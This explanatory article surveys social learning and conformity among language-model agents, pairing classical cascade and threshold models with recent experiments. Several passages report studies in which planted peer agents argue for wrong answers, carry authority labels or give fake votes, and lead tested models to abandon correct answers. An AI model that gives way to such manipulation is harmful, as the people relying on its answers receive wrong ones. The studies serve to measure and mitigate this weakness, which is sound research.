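# Social learning and imitation among populations of language-model agents

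## What does it mean for language-model agents to learn from one another?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, a task and some way of acting on its output, such as casting a vote or placing an order. Some agents also have a memory, a store of text about past events. Agents form a population when the choices of some can become inputs to others. A social signal is any text an agent receives about others' choices, such as a count, a list or a conversation.

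Economists and biologists studied social learning long before language models existed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as updating beliefs after watching what others do, seeing how it turns out, or talking to them. In one of its examples, patients refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. Most work on social learning among language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026. The word "learning" needs some care when applied to these agents, because an agent can end up matching its peers without having found out anything about the options.

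Agents already see one another's output in several places. A model that recommends songs or products may use popularity counts that other models have contributed to. Shopping agents read reviews, and a trading agent reads prices that other agents' orders may have moved. The most visible case is Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026. Its members post, comment and vote, and the feed can rank posts by votes, so an agent's vote can affect what others read. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents there in eight months. Many Moltbook agents also work as personal assistants and coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

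Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents behave without human direction, though. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered accounts to some 17,000 people and found that the site could not check whether an account acted on its own. The number of weekly active agents has also fallen, from about 124,000 at launch to less than a tenth of that.

### How a social signal enters an agent

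A social signal can be as small as two people's answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that put a model in a meeting with 19 others, who would decide by majority whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for the apple, then added that two people the model had informally asked had both said banana. With no other signal from the group, the model had to return one vote.

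The model processes this like any other prompt. It computes the probabilities of its next word from all the text before it, including the two answers, and those answers may make "Banana" more probable. If so, the agent has imitated, meaning that it has become more likely to choose an option because it saw others choose it.

An agent can use what it observed of another agent only as long as it has the text recording it. Without memory, it loses that text when the next task begins with a fresh prompt. With memory, the observation can come back days later. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that shop in a market during the day and then go on first dates, each with 80 turns of conversation. An agent's memory stores the conversation and what the partner wore, such as an Armani blazer, which can affect what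 the agent buys the next day.

Agents can pass on whole procedures in the same way, using skill files, which are written instructions that an agent reads when it works on a task. Because a skill file is text, one agent can copy another's, revise it and share the new version without changing the underlying model, as Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) explain in *From Solo to Social Learning*. Agents can already download such files from the code-sharing site GitHub.

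### Change in context and change by training

A model's weights are the numbers that turn its input into probabilities. Training adjusts them in small steps over a vast number of examples, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. A vote in a prompt, a date in a memory or a copied skill file can change what an agent does without changing its weights. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

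There is an exact sense in which text can stand in for training, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked it out. Inside the model, a component called attention gathers information from the earlier text into a list of numbers (a vector) and hands it on to a layer that multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. Call the vector *a* when the prompt lacks the peers' votes, and *a* + *d* when the votes are there. With the votes, the layer computes W(*a* + *d*). In the simplest case it would compute the same thing without the votes if someone replaced W by W + ΔW, where

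ΔW = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

because ΔW times *a* is exactly W*d*. Reading the votes thus has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extended the result to current designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3, where the edited model, without the text, produced the same output as the original model with it. No computer carries out this edit when an agent reads a prompt. The equivalence is mathematical, the edit differs from one word to the next, and it vanishes with the text.

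The effects of training last, but training is slow and expensive. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, point out that retraining a model after every session would cost far too much, and that training on a handful of recent interactions tends to damage its general abilities. Rewriting the prompt, memory or skill files is cheap and takes effect immediately. However, *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) reports that training can build in ways of reasoning that a short memory entry fails to capture.

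Changes to the text around a model are also easy to lose. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent first handled requests with missing details, which it had to ask the user for. It then handled complete requests, where needless questions counted against it. A method that rewrites the agent's prompt from experience raised success on the incomplete requests by 15.5 percentage points, but by the end of the complete requests the agent had lost 13 of those points. These agents had no peers and learned from their own results, but advice copied from a peer would be stored in the same prompt and could be lost in the same way.

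Training still matters to social learning because it shapes how an agent reacts to a signal. Earlier research on machines that learn from each other mostly used agents that start with no knowledge and discover through trial and reward whether copying helps. Language-model agents, by contrast, have already been trained on a great deal of human writing. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that this calls for a different theory, since the agents bring expectations about social behaviour to their first encounter.

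### Utility, reward and value

Suppose an agent books dinner for someone on three evenings and can choose between two restaurants. At the North, 70 per cent of meals are good. The South is new, and its meals are either always good or never good, with equal probability. One visit is enough to tell which.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, say 1 for a good meal and 0 for a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides a problem like this into acts (the two bookings), states outside the agent's control (whether the South is any good) and outcomes (the meal). The agent compares acts by their average utility, weighted by probability. For tonight alone, booking the North has an average utility of 0.7 and booking the South 0.5. The theory doesn't specify which outcomes an agent should prefer. For example, it doesn't require anyone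 to rank chocolate ice cream above vanilla, as the Alignment Forum's entry *utility function* notes.

A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent gets that number as feedback. Reward matches utility if the designer gives 1 for each good meal, but not if the designer gives 1 for each completed booking, because then the reward doesn't depend on how good the food is.

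A value function measures how good a situation or a plan is in the long run, usually as the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Three evenings at the North are worth 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. An agent that starts at the South can expect 0.5 tonight. If the South turns out good, two more evenings there bring 2; if it doesn't, two evenings at the North bring 1.4. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.4 = 2.2. So starting at the South is better over the three evenings, even though it is the worse choice for tonight alone.

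Suppose the agent now receives a social signal that the South is full every night, and this raises the probability that the South is good from 0.5 to 0.8. The South is then the better choice even for tonight. Only the agent's belief has changed, since a good meal still scores 1. If the agent began to score a meal at the South above an equally good one at the North because other people eat there, its preference would have changed too. Economists call a preference that arises from the social process endogenous. In practice, few language-model agents contain any of these functions as explicit numbers. The prompt states a goal in words, and an observer who talks about the agent's utility function is usually summarising its choices.

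### Four reasons for matching others

The agent that books the full restaurant may be responding to information, since the diners there have presumably tasted the food. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. The referee can't judge quality perfectly, so the earlier rejection is evidence and should make the referee more inclined to reject the paper, even if the referee doesn't care about agreeing with colleagues.

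Matching others' behaviour can also be beneficial in itself. Drivers benefit from keeping to the same side of the road as other drivers, and either side would work. A diner who wants to eat with friends already values their company, so has a reason to join them even if the crowd reveals nothing about the food. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish such cases from social learning because behaviour converges without anyone having learned.

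Approval is a separate motive. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, where a person accepts what others report as evidence about reality, from normative influence, where a person conforms to what others expect. Students in their experiment matched the lengths of lines after seeing what they believed were three other people's answers, which were unanimous and wrong. Students who answered anonymously made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of those answers. Students who also answered anonymously, but were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, averaged 12.47 such errors, though the lines were no harder to see. Nearly half of the students offered the prize mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to their group.

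It is doubtful that a model can seek approval in anything like this sense, but text about approval does change its output. When Bito and colleagues changed one sentence of the fruit prompt to make a secret ballot a named one, four of six models sided with their peers more often. When the researchers added that the vote would count in a performance review, five did, including GPT-5.1, which the named ballot had barely affected. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook post more after one of their posts has received many upvotes.

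A model may also just continue a pattern. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small circuit, the induction head, that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. Once "Michael Jordan" has appeared in a text, for example, the next "Michael" makes "Jordan" likely. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments that disable these heads in a small model show that its in-context learning depends on them, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models. A prompt that repeats "banana" might make another "banana" more likely through this mechanism alone, without any judgement about fruit or people. How much of the copying among agents works this way is an open question. Cross and colleagues apply a broader version of the idea to humans as well as models. They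 propose that both act by completing the pattern of what someone like them does in such a situation, and need not be maximising anything.

All of these motives lead to the same booking, so behaviour alone rarely shows which one is at work. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) partly separates them by using cases in which the agent's own evidence and the choices of others cancel out exactly, so that information gives no reason to lean either way. In an investment task the models leaned towards their own evidence, and in a more uncertain legal task they leaned towards the others. Something besides information influenced them in the legal task, though the test can't show whether they were seeking approval or following a pattern. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) removed the instruction to fit in from the prompts of dissenting agents. Conformity fell by 14 percentage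 points on average across eight models, but three of them stayed above 83 per cent whatever the prompt, so watching the others talk was enough to produce conformity without the instruction.

### Signals from outside and from within

The experimenters invented the two people who said banana, and each agent reads about the same two people no matter how earlier agents voted. Such a signal is useful for measuring how strongly one agent reacts, but it cannot grow as more agents vote.

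In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) set up populations of agents that recommended songs one after another. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the song's count, and the next agent saw the updated counts. All counts began at zero, so any popularity a song acquired came from the agents themselves.

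Ferrarotti and colleagues write such a loop as two rules. Each agent *i* forms its next internal state from what it observes of the world, *e*, and what it receives from other agents, *d*:

*h*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ(*t*+1), *d*ᵢ(*t*+1))

What the agents receive depends in turn on the states they were all in a moment before:

(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)(*t*+1) = φₜ(*h*₁(*t*), …, *h*ₙ(*t*))

In the fruit experiment, the researchers entered *d* as a constant, and the second rule does not apply. In the song experiment, both rules apply, and each agent is both a source and a receiver.

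Agents in such a population can agree without copying one another, since agents built on the same model may like the same songs before they see how often others have recommended them. To detect copying, researchers therefore need an independent baseline of what the same agents choose when they see no social signal. Hashemi and colleagues ran a separate world of 1,440 agents per model, showed them no recommendation counts, and took each song's share of the recommendations as its intrinsic appeal to that model. If a song gets 5 per cent of the recommendations both there and among agents who see the counts, there is no sign of copying. If its share is 30 per cent among agents who see the counts, they have herded, meaning that their choices have moved towards one another's and away from the baseline. Herding becomes a cascade when each copied recommendation raises the count that sways the next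 agent.

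## How can copying lead a group away from what its members know?

A cascade can start even when every member of a group reasons correctly and cares only about choosing well. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose one after another between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each also has a private signal, meaning evidence that nobody else can see, such as a tip from a friend. The signals are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first.

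That person goes to A. The second person can work out that the first had a signal for A, which cancels the second's own signal for B. This leaves only the 51 per cent in favour of A, so the second person goes there too. The third sees two people at A, but the second would have gone there with either signal, so that choice reveals nothing about the second's signal. The third is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them. All 100 people eat at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

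If the second person had been someone who always acts on their own signal, the third would have learned of a signal for B and gone there too, and so would everyone else. The second person lost nothing by joining the crowd, but doing so deprived the others of a piece of evidence. Banerjee calls this a herd externality. In the paper's main model, people look for the one asset that pays among a continuous range of assets, and there is always some chance that nobody finds it, however large the population. If people chose without watching one another, someone in a large enough population would find it.

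### The sequential model

The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues has a similar model that is easier to work through with numbers. Agents decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. The crop is good or bad with equal probability, and an agent should adopt it if it is more likely to be good than bad. Each agent gets a private signal, high or low, which is right with probability *q*. It also sees all earlier agents' choices, but not their signals. An agent that finds good and bad equally likely tosses a coin. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the crop is good.

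Agent 1 has only its own signal and follows it. Agent 2 can infer that signal from agent 1's choice. If agent 2's own signal matches, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and agent 2 tosses the coin.

Now suppose both have adopted and agent 3 has a low signal. Agent 1 must have had a high signal, which cancels agent 3's low one. That leaves agent 2's choice, which is weak evidence because agent 2 may have decided by the coin. After seeing agent 1 adopt, agent 2 would adopt 85 per cent of the time if the crop is good and 65 per cent of the time if it is bad. The probability that the crop is good is therefore 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or about 57 per cent, so agent 3 should adopt despite its own low signal.

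Agent 3 would also have adopted with a high signal, so agent 4 learns nothing from its choice and faces the same decision. From then on, no agent's choice depends on its own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, a stricter notion than self-reinforcing herding.

If agents 1 and 2 chose differently, their choices cancel and agent 3 starts afresh, as if it were first. All the possibilities after two agents are:

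| Signals of agents 1 and 2 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.49 | Correct cascade |
| High, low | 0.21 | Correct cascade or no cascade, depending on the coin |
| Low, high | 0.21 | Wrong cascade or no cascade, depending on the coin |
| Low, low | 0.09 | Wrong cascade |

Adding these up, with half of each 0.21 going either way, gives

correct cascade: *q*(1 + *q*)/2 = 0.595

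wrong cascade: (1 − *q*)(2 − *q*)/2 = 0.195

no cascade: *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.21

Each further pair of agents has the same 21 per cent chance of not starting a cascade, so the chance of no cascade after ten agents is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04 per cent. Almost every queue ends in a cascade, and about 25 per cent of these cascades (0.195 / 0.79) are wrong.

### How much information the group loses

A single agent who follows its own signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so copying helps the later agents a little, but it makes poor use of what the group knows. If three agents voted without seeing one another's choices, their majority would be wrong 22 per cent of the time, which is less often than in a queue of any length. A majority of 100 such votes would be wrong less than once in 60,000.

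The queue does so badly because a choice to adopt or reject reveals little about what the agent knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if agents could see earlier signals, a long enough run of opposing signals would change what they do. Banerjee shows that finer choices can have the same effect. When each person announces a numerical estimate, others can work back to the evidence behind it, and the estimates converge on the truth.

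Banerjee also proposes stopping the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. With *q* = 0.7, if 15 agents choose without seeing each other's choices, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time, and everyone who comes later can use that result. The drawback is that those 15 have only their own signals to use.

Having the best-informed agent go first can even hurt the agents that follow. Suppose agent 1's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. Agent 2 should then always copy agent 1, and so should the rest, so they all rely on one signal and have a 71 per cent chance of being right. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the later agents would do better if agent 1 were slightly less informed than they are, because agent 2 would then use its own signal.

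### Why new information breaks a cascade

The two adoptions that start a cascade make it about 75 per cent likely that the crop is good. Two thousand more adoptions don't change that probability for anyone who knows that the later agents were copying. A cascade can therefore look like overwhelming agreement even though it rests on two choices, one of which may have been made by coin toss.

Suppose a public report now says the crop is bad, and such reports are right only 60 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than any one agent's signal. But an agent with a low signal was only 57 per cent confident that the crop was good, and the report lowers this to 47 per cent, so the agent now rejects the crop. An agent with a high signal still adopts it. Choices depend on signals again, so later agents can learn from those choices.

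Repeated public reports make it likely, though not certain, that the group switches to the right answer. In a calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues with 1,000 agents whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81 per cent without public information, 86 per cent with an average of one public signal along the way, and 98 per cent with an average of ten. But a noisy report before anyone has chosen can make some agents worse off, because the early choices then reveal less.

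A village in New Mexico has been cited as a possible real case. Farmers there adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero to 60 per cent in two years. Two years later the share had fallen to 3 per cent because the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. The quick reversal fits the model, but under most theories people would also give up a crop that tasted worse.

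### Cumulative advantage

Copying can produce a lopsided result even if no one infers anything. In a model called a Pólya urn, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. In a version with songs, two songs start with one recommendation each, and every newcomer recommends one of them with a probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far.

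Suppose the first newcomer picks song A, which then has two of the three recommendations. The next picks A with probability 2/3, and if that happens, A has three of four. Suppose the third newcomer then picks B, which had a 1 in 4 chance, and the fourth picks A, making the count four to two. Another recommendation for A would raise its share from 67 to 71 per cent, whereas the first newcomer's raised it from 50 to 67. After a hundred recommendations, one more hardly changes the share, so it settles down.

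Each song's share of the recommendations can settle at any value. After 100 newcomers, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, and there is about an even chance that one song has received at least three quarters of the new recommendations. If the newcomers had tossed fair coins instead, the chance of a split that uneven would be less than one in a million. The more recommended song may be no better than the other, and the newcomers may have picked it only because they came across it more often. Sociologists call this kind of process cumulative advantage.

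### Thresholds

In Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, another reason people respond to numbers is that each rioter's risk of arrest falls as more people join. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before they will. This is the simplest kind of response function, with a probability of joining that is zero below the threshold and one at or above it.

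Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

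The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have joined by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people with a threshold of *x* or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The original crowd stops only at 100 per cent, while the altered crowd stops at 1 per cent. Granovetter observes that a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, though the crowds are almost identical. The average attitude in a group is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do.

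Real crowds may be less sensitive to such changes in the group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that outcomes became less sensitive to them when a small amount of randomness was added to individual behaviour. Randomness could help in Granovetter's example because a single person joining one step early would bridge the gap in thresholds.

### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether the same songs would win if a music chart were rerun, which is impossible with a real chart. They used a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded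 each song. Every count started at zero. One version of the experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and the other showed them in a list with the most downloaded song at the top. Hashemi and colleagues later borrowed the design for their language models.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent visitors, who saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Ranking the songs by popularity increased both effects. The songs that independent visitors liked best never did very badly, and those they liked least never became big hits, but most songs could have almost any level of success.

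*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzes these data, splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In the grid version, the average correlation between a song's popularity rank and its rank among independent visitors rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Downloads by independent visitors alone would have given 0.79, so the influence of the early choices had almost disappeared. With the ranked list, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the 0.75 that independent choices would have given, and it fell in one of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors, faced with 48 unknown songs, tried a few and missed the best ones, while later visitors could use the counts to find good songs.

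Whether a group corrects itself depends on how strongly its members respond to earlier choices. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95 per cent of the early choices went to A. If the next people give equal weight to both figures, 55 per cent of them choose A. This is still a majority, but it lowers A's share of all choices, so later people see a weaker signal and choose A even less often. For A to keep its undeserved lead, people must choose it at least as often as its share of past choices. In the Pólya urn, the chance of choosing A equals that share, so an early lead tends neither to grow nor to shrink.

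Van de Rijt found that people usually respond less strongly than this, even where they should copy according to the theory of informational cascades. In one laboratory experiment with coloured balls, 77 per cent of participants guessed wrong when about 90 per cent of the earlier guesses were wrong, and 57 per cent guessed wrong when 64 per cent of the earlier guesses were.

He then ran a longer test with 5,068 people, who answered seven two-option questions on matters from wallpaper to elections. Invented counts gave the less popular option a lead of about 93 per cent. By the end, the other option had won a majority on all seven questions.

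The result changed in another condition, where participants could no longer see every option. Each person saw only what two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked, and if those two agreed, the program made the same choice automatically. The inferior option kept its lead on two of the seven questions. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports lock-in even without such a restriction, when a slight lead influences choices more than the difference in quality between two options does. So self-correction is common among people but far from guaranteed. It also doesn't undo everything that Salganik and colleagues found, since the best song can return to the top of the chart and still have a much bigger lead than it would have had without the counts.

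### Which assumptions are doubtful for language models

The arithmetic of the queue assumes that one agent's signal can be wrong while the next agent's is right. Copies of one model often make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized open models for rough estimates of various quantities, before any of the agents had communicated. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.906. The number of independent answers that *N* such answers are worth is

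*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

which for 30 agents is 1.1. Averaging the answers of 30 agents reduced the error of a single agent by a median of only 1.7 per cent. Had the errors on each question been free of this shared part, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

Mixing models has limited benefit because their errors are still correlated. In that study, the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so 30 of their answers would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that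 accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

Comparing such agents with 100 independent voters is misleading. They would do little better by voting separately, so copying loses less information. The classical loss is more likely when agents have different evidence, for example because each has read different documents.

It is also unclear how closely the agents' reasoning matches what the theory assumes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, when they answer without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models followed the rule exactly in simpler problems and came close in hard ones when they could run code. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the rule more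 closely, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that they follow it less closely as a long interaction goes on.

An agent in a queue also has to recognise which earlier choices were copies. Suppose it sees ten adoptions and treats each as a separate high signal. With *q* = 0.7, it would put the odds that the crop is good at (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1, when the correct odds are about 3 to 1. A weak public report would not change this agent's choice. The prediction that cascades are fragile therefore applies to agents that discount copied choices, and a population that treats every choice as independent evidence could stay wrong for much longer.

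Granovetter's crowd depends on its members differing in how many others they need to see act before joining in. If 100 identical agents each need to see five others act, none will start, but five fake votes would make all 100 join in. Language-model agents are rarely this uniform. Programs usually pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, which gives even identical agents some of the randomness that Macy and Evtushenko studied. Developers can also vary the prompts, as Hashemi and colleagues did by giving their agents different ages, backgrounds and favourite kinds of music. It takes an experiment to tell whether such personas make agents differ in how readily they copy or only in their musical taste.

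## What makes a single agent give way to its peers?

To measure how readily an agent copies its peers, researchers usually test one decision at a time and write the peers' answers themselves, as in the fruit experiment. The agent answers a question alone, then sees the peers' answers and answers again, and the researchers check whether its answer changed.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments of the 1950s, in which several confederates all gave the same wrong answer. They note that people's error rate in such experiments levels off at 30 to 40 per cent, with three or four confederates. They tested 12 open models that can read images, asking, for example, which of two coloured squares matched a third. They used only images for which a model answered correctly with certainty when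 alone. Each model then saw up to ten wrong answers from other "participants". All 12 became more likely to answer wrongly, and some answered wrongly almost every time.

### Confidence and difficulty

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a single peer on six sets of multiple-choice questions, three on facts and three on opinions or social situations. They measured the model's confidence in each answer by the probability it assigned to it, and used the resulting ranking to choose the peer's answer. If the model gave A 45 per cent, B 40 per cent and D 2 per cent, the peer could answer B, the model's second choice, or D, its last.

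The model changed its answer 48 per cent of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice and 29 per cent when the peer gave its last choice. It changed most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and a lot in the peer's. Cho and colleagues call the latter "perceived confidence", meaning how plausible the model found that answer before it heard from the peer, not how sure the peer sounded. Part of the result is therefore unsurprising, because a model that finds two answers almost equally plausible needs little influence to switch between them. The 29 per cent is harder to explain this way, since the model had considered those answers the least likely.

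The same peer had much less effect on easy questions. On a set of school science questions, where the model scored 93 per cent alone, it changed 9 per cent of its answers when the peer gave the model's second choice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with up to ten options, it changed 51 per cent.

Bellina and colleagues varied the difficulty directly by making the colours more alike. The closer the colours, the more often the model Qwen2.5 32B gave way, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A model's confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference. This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues, but Bellina and colleagues used only images that the models had answered with near certainty, so confidence may have varied too little to show an effect.

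The largest of these studies, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), also points to ability. It tested 23 open models with four peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models gave up 22.8 per cent of their correct answers for the peers' answer on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions; 54.8 per cent on GPQA, which contains hard science questions; and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. But four peers also overturned 14.7 per cent of the MMLU answers and 34.4 per cent of the GPQA answers that the models had kept against one wrong peer.

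More accurate models gave way less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of parameters made no difference. Models also gave way less in subjects where accuracy was higher (a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects). The models in all these studies are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. If the pattern holds for stronger models, they will stand firm on many of these questions and give way on harder ones.

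### Who the peers are and how many agree

Conformity in people stops rising after three or four confederates, but in most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested, it kept rising as the number of peers grew. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off as it does in people. In tests with Qwen2.5 32B, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers gave the right answer and almost disappeared when half did.

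When a question has only two options, a peer that disagrees with a wrong majority must be giving the right answer, so the test can't show whether the dissent helps by breaking the unanimity or by supplying the right answer. Hussain and Nielbo separated these effects by using questions with more than two options. When one of the four peers gave the right answer, the share of correct answers that models abandoned on MMLU fell from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent. A dissenter that gave a different wrong answer produced no reliable improvement.

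A majority also matters when the peers give reasons. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent decide after reading five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence justification. Some peers had instructions to argue for a particular wrong option, and the rest tried to answer correctly. The researchers used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. One set of questions described people of different genders without giving enough information to answer, so the right answer was "unknown". GPT-4o's accuracy on these was 97 per cent with no misleading peers and 96 per cent with two. It fell to 83 per cent with three, 38 with four and 17 with five.

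Extra reasoning did not prevent the drop. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 99 per cent on similar questions about race with two misleading peers, 67 per cent with three and 28 per cent with five. However, the prompts told the deciding agent to combine the peers' views into one conclusion, so an agent that sided with four peers out of five was partly following instructions.

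How the peers are described also affects conformity. Bellina and colleagues assigned each model a nationality, an ethnicity or a group named by a letter. Models conformed more when the peers shared their label, by up to about 60 per cent, even when the label was an arbitrary letter. Replies described as coming from "right here" or "right now" had more influence than those from several metres away or several minutes ago. Calling the peers scientists, judges or policemen raised conformity by about 15 per cent on average, while calling them children or chatbots lowered it. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer, consistent with the effect of named ballots in the fruit experiment.

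In tests by Cho and colleagues, agents changed 51 per cent of answers when a peer was described as having a graduate degree and 46 per cent when it was described as having a high school diploma. Expertise mattered more on GPQA, where agents changed 72 per cent of answers when the peer was described as an expert in the question's field and 46 per cent when it was described as an expert in another field.

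Following a peer labeled an expert is sensible if the label is true, but a model has no way to check it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave some of six peers titles such as "team leader" and had them disagree with the others. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the share of answers that moved to their side rose by about 30 percentage points when those peers were right and 28 when they were wrong.

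Conformity also depends on the topic. In the simulated conversations in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, average conformity across eight models was 96 per cent in scenarios about personal relationships, 90 per cent in workplace scenarios and 78 per cent in political ones.

### How the peers present their answers

Cho and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the same split of opinion: a count, a percentage, a list of the agents on each side, each agent's answer in turn, and each answer with a reason. On factual questions, the first four each changed 21 or 22 per cent of answers, and the version with reasons changed 30 per cent.

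When the model saw counts or percentages, it mostly kept its answer if more peers agreed with it than disagreed. When it saw peers' reasons, the number on each side hardly mattered, and it often changed its answer even when most peers supported it. The model also changed its answer more often if it read the disagreeing peers first, although the information was the same.

Hussain and Nielbo's models gave way less often when their peers claimed certainty. When all four peers gave a wrong answer and said they were "absolutely certain", the models gave up 18.6 per cent of their correct answers on MMLU, down from 22.8, and 58.3 per cent on SimpleQA, down from 71.0. Adding a reason raised the shares slightly above the original figures, to 24.9 and 74.2 per cent. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence. But the reason was always the same stock sentence, that the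 answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". Since this contains no evidence about any question, the models may have been responding to the form of an argument.

Misleading peers sway an agent more when their arguments are better. Ko and colleagues tested this by changing which model wrote the peers' justifications. In one task, an agent running on the small model Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether a request needed an outside tool. It was right 46 per cent of the time when its three misleading peers ran on the same model, but only 28 per cent when the larger Qwen2.5 14B wrote their arguments. Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, though the agent could judge its peers' ability only from what they wrote. In several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled the Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, which suggests that a familiar style also persuades.

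A single talkative peer can also lower an agent's accuracy. Ko and colleagues lengthened one misleading peer's justification from a sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about gender and race, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions where the text contained the answer and almost nothing where it didn't. Three paragraphs have room for more arguments than one sentence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

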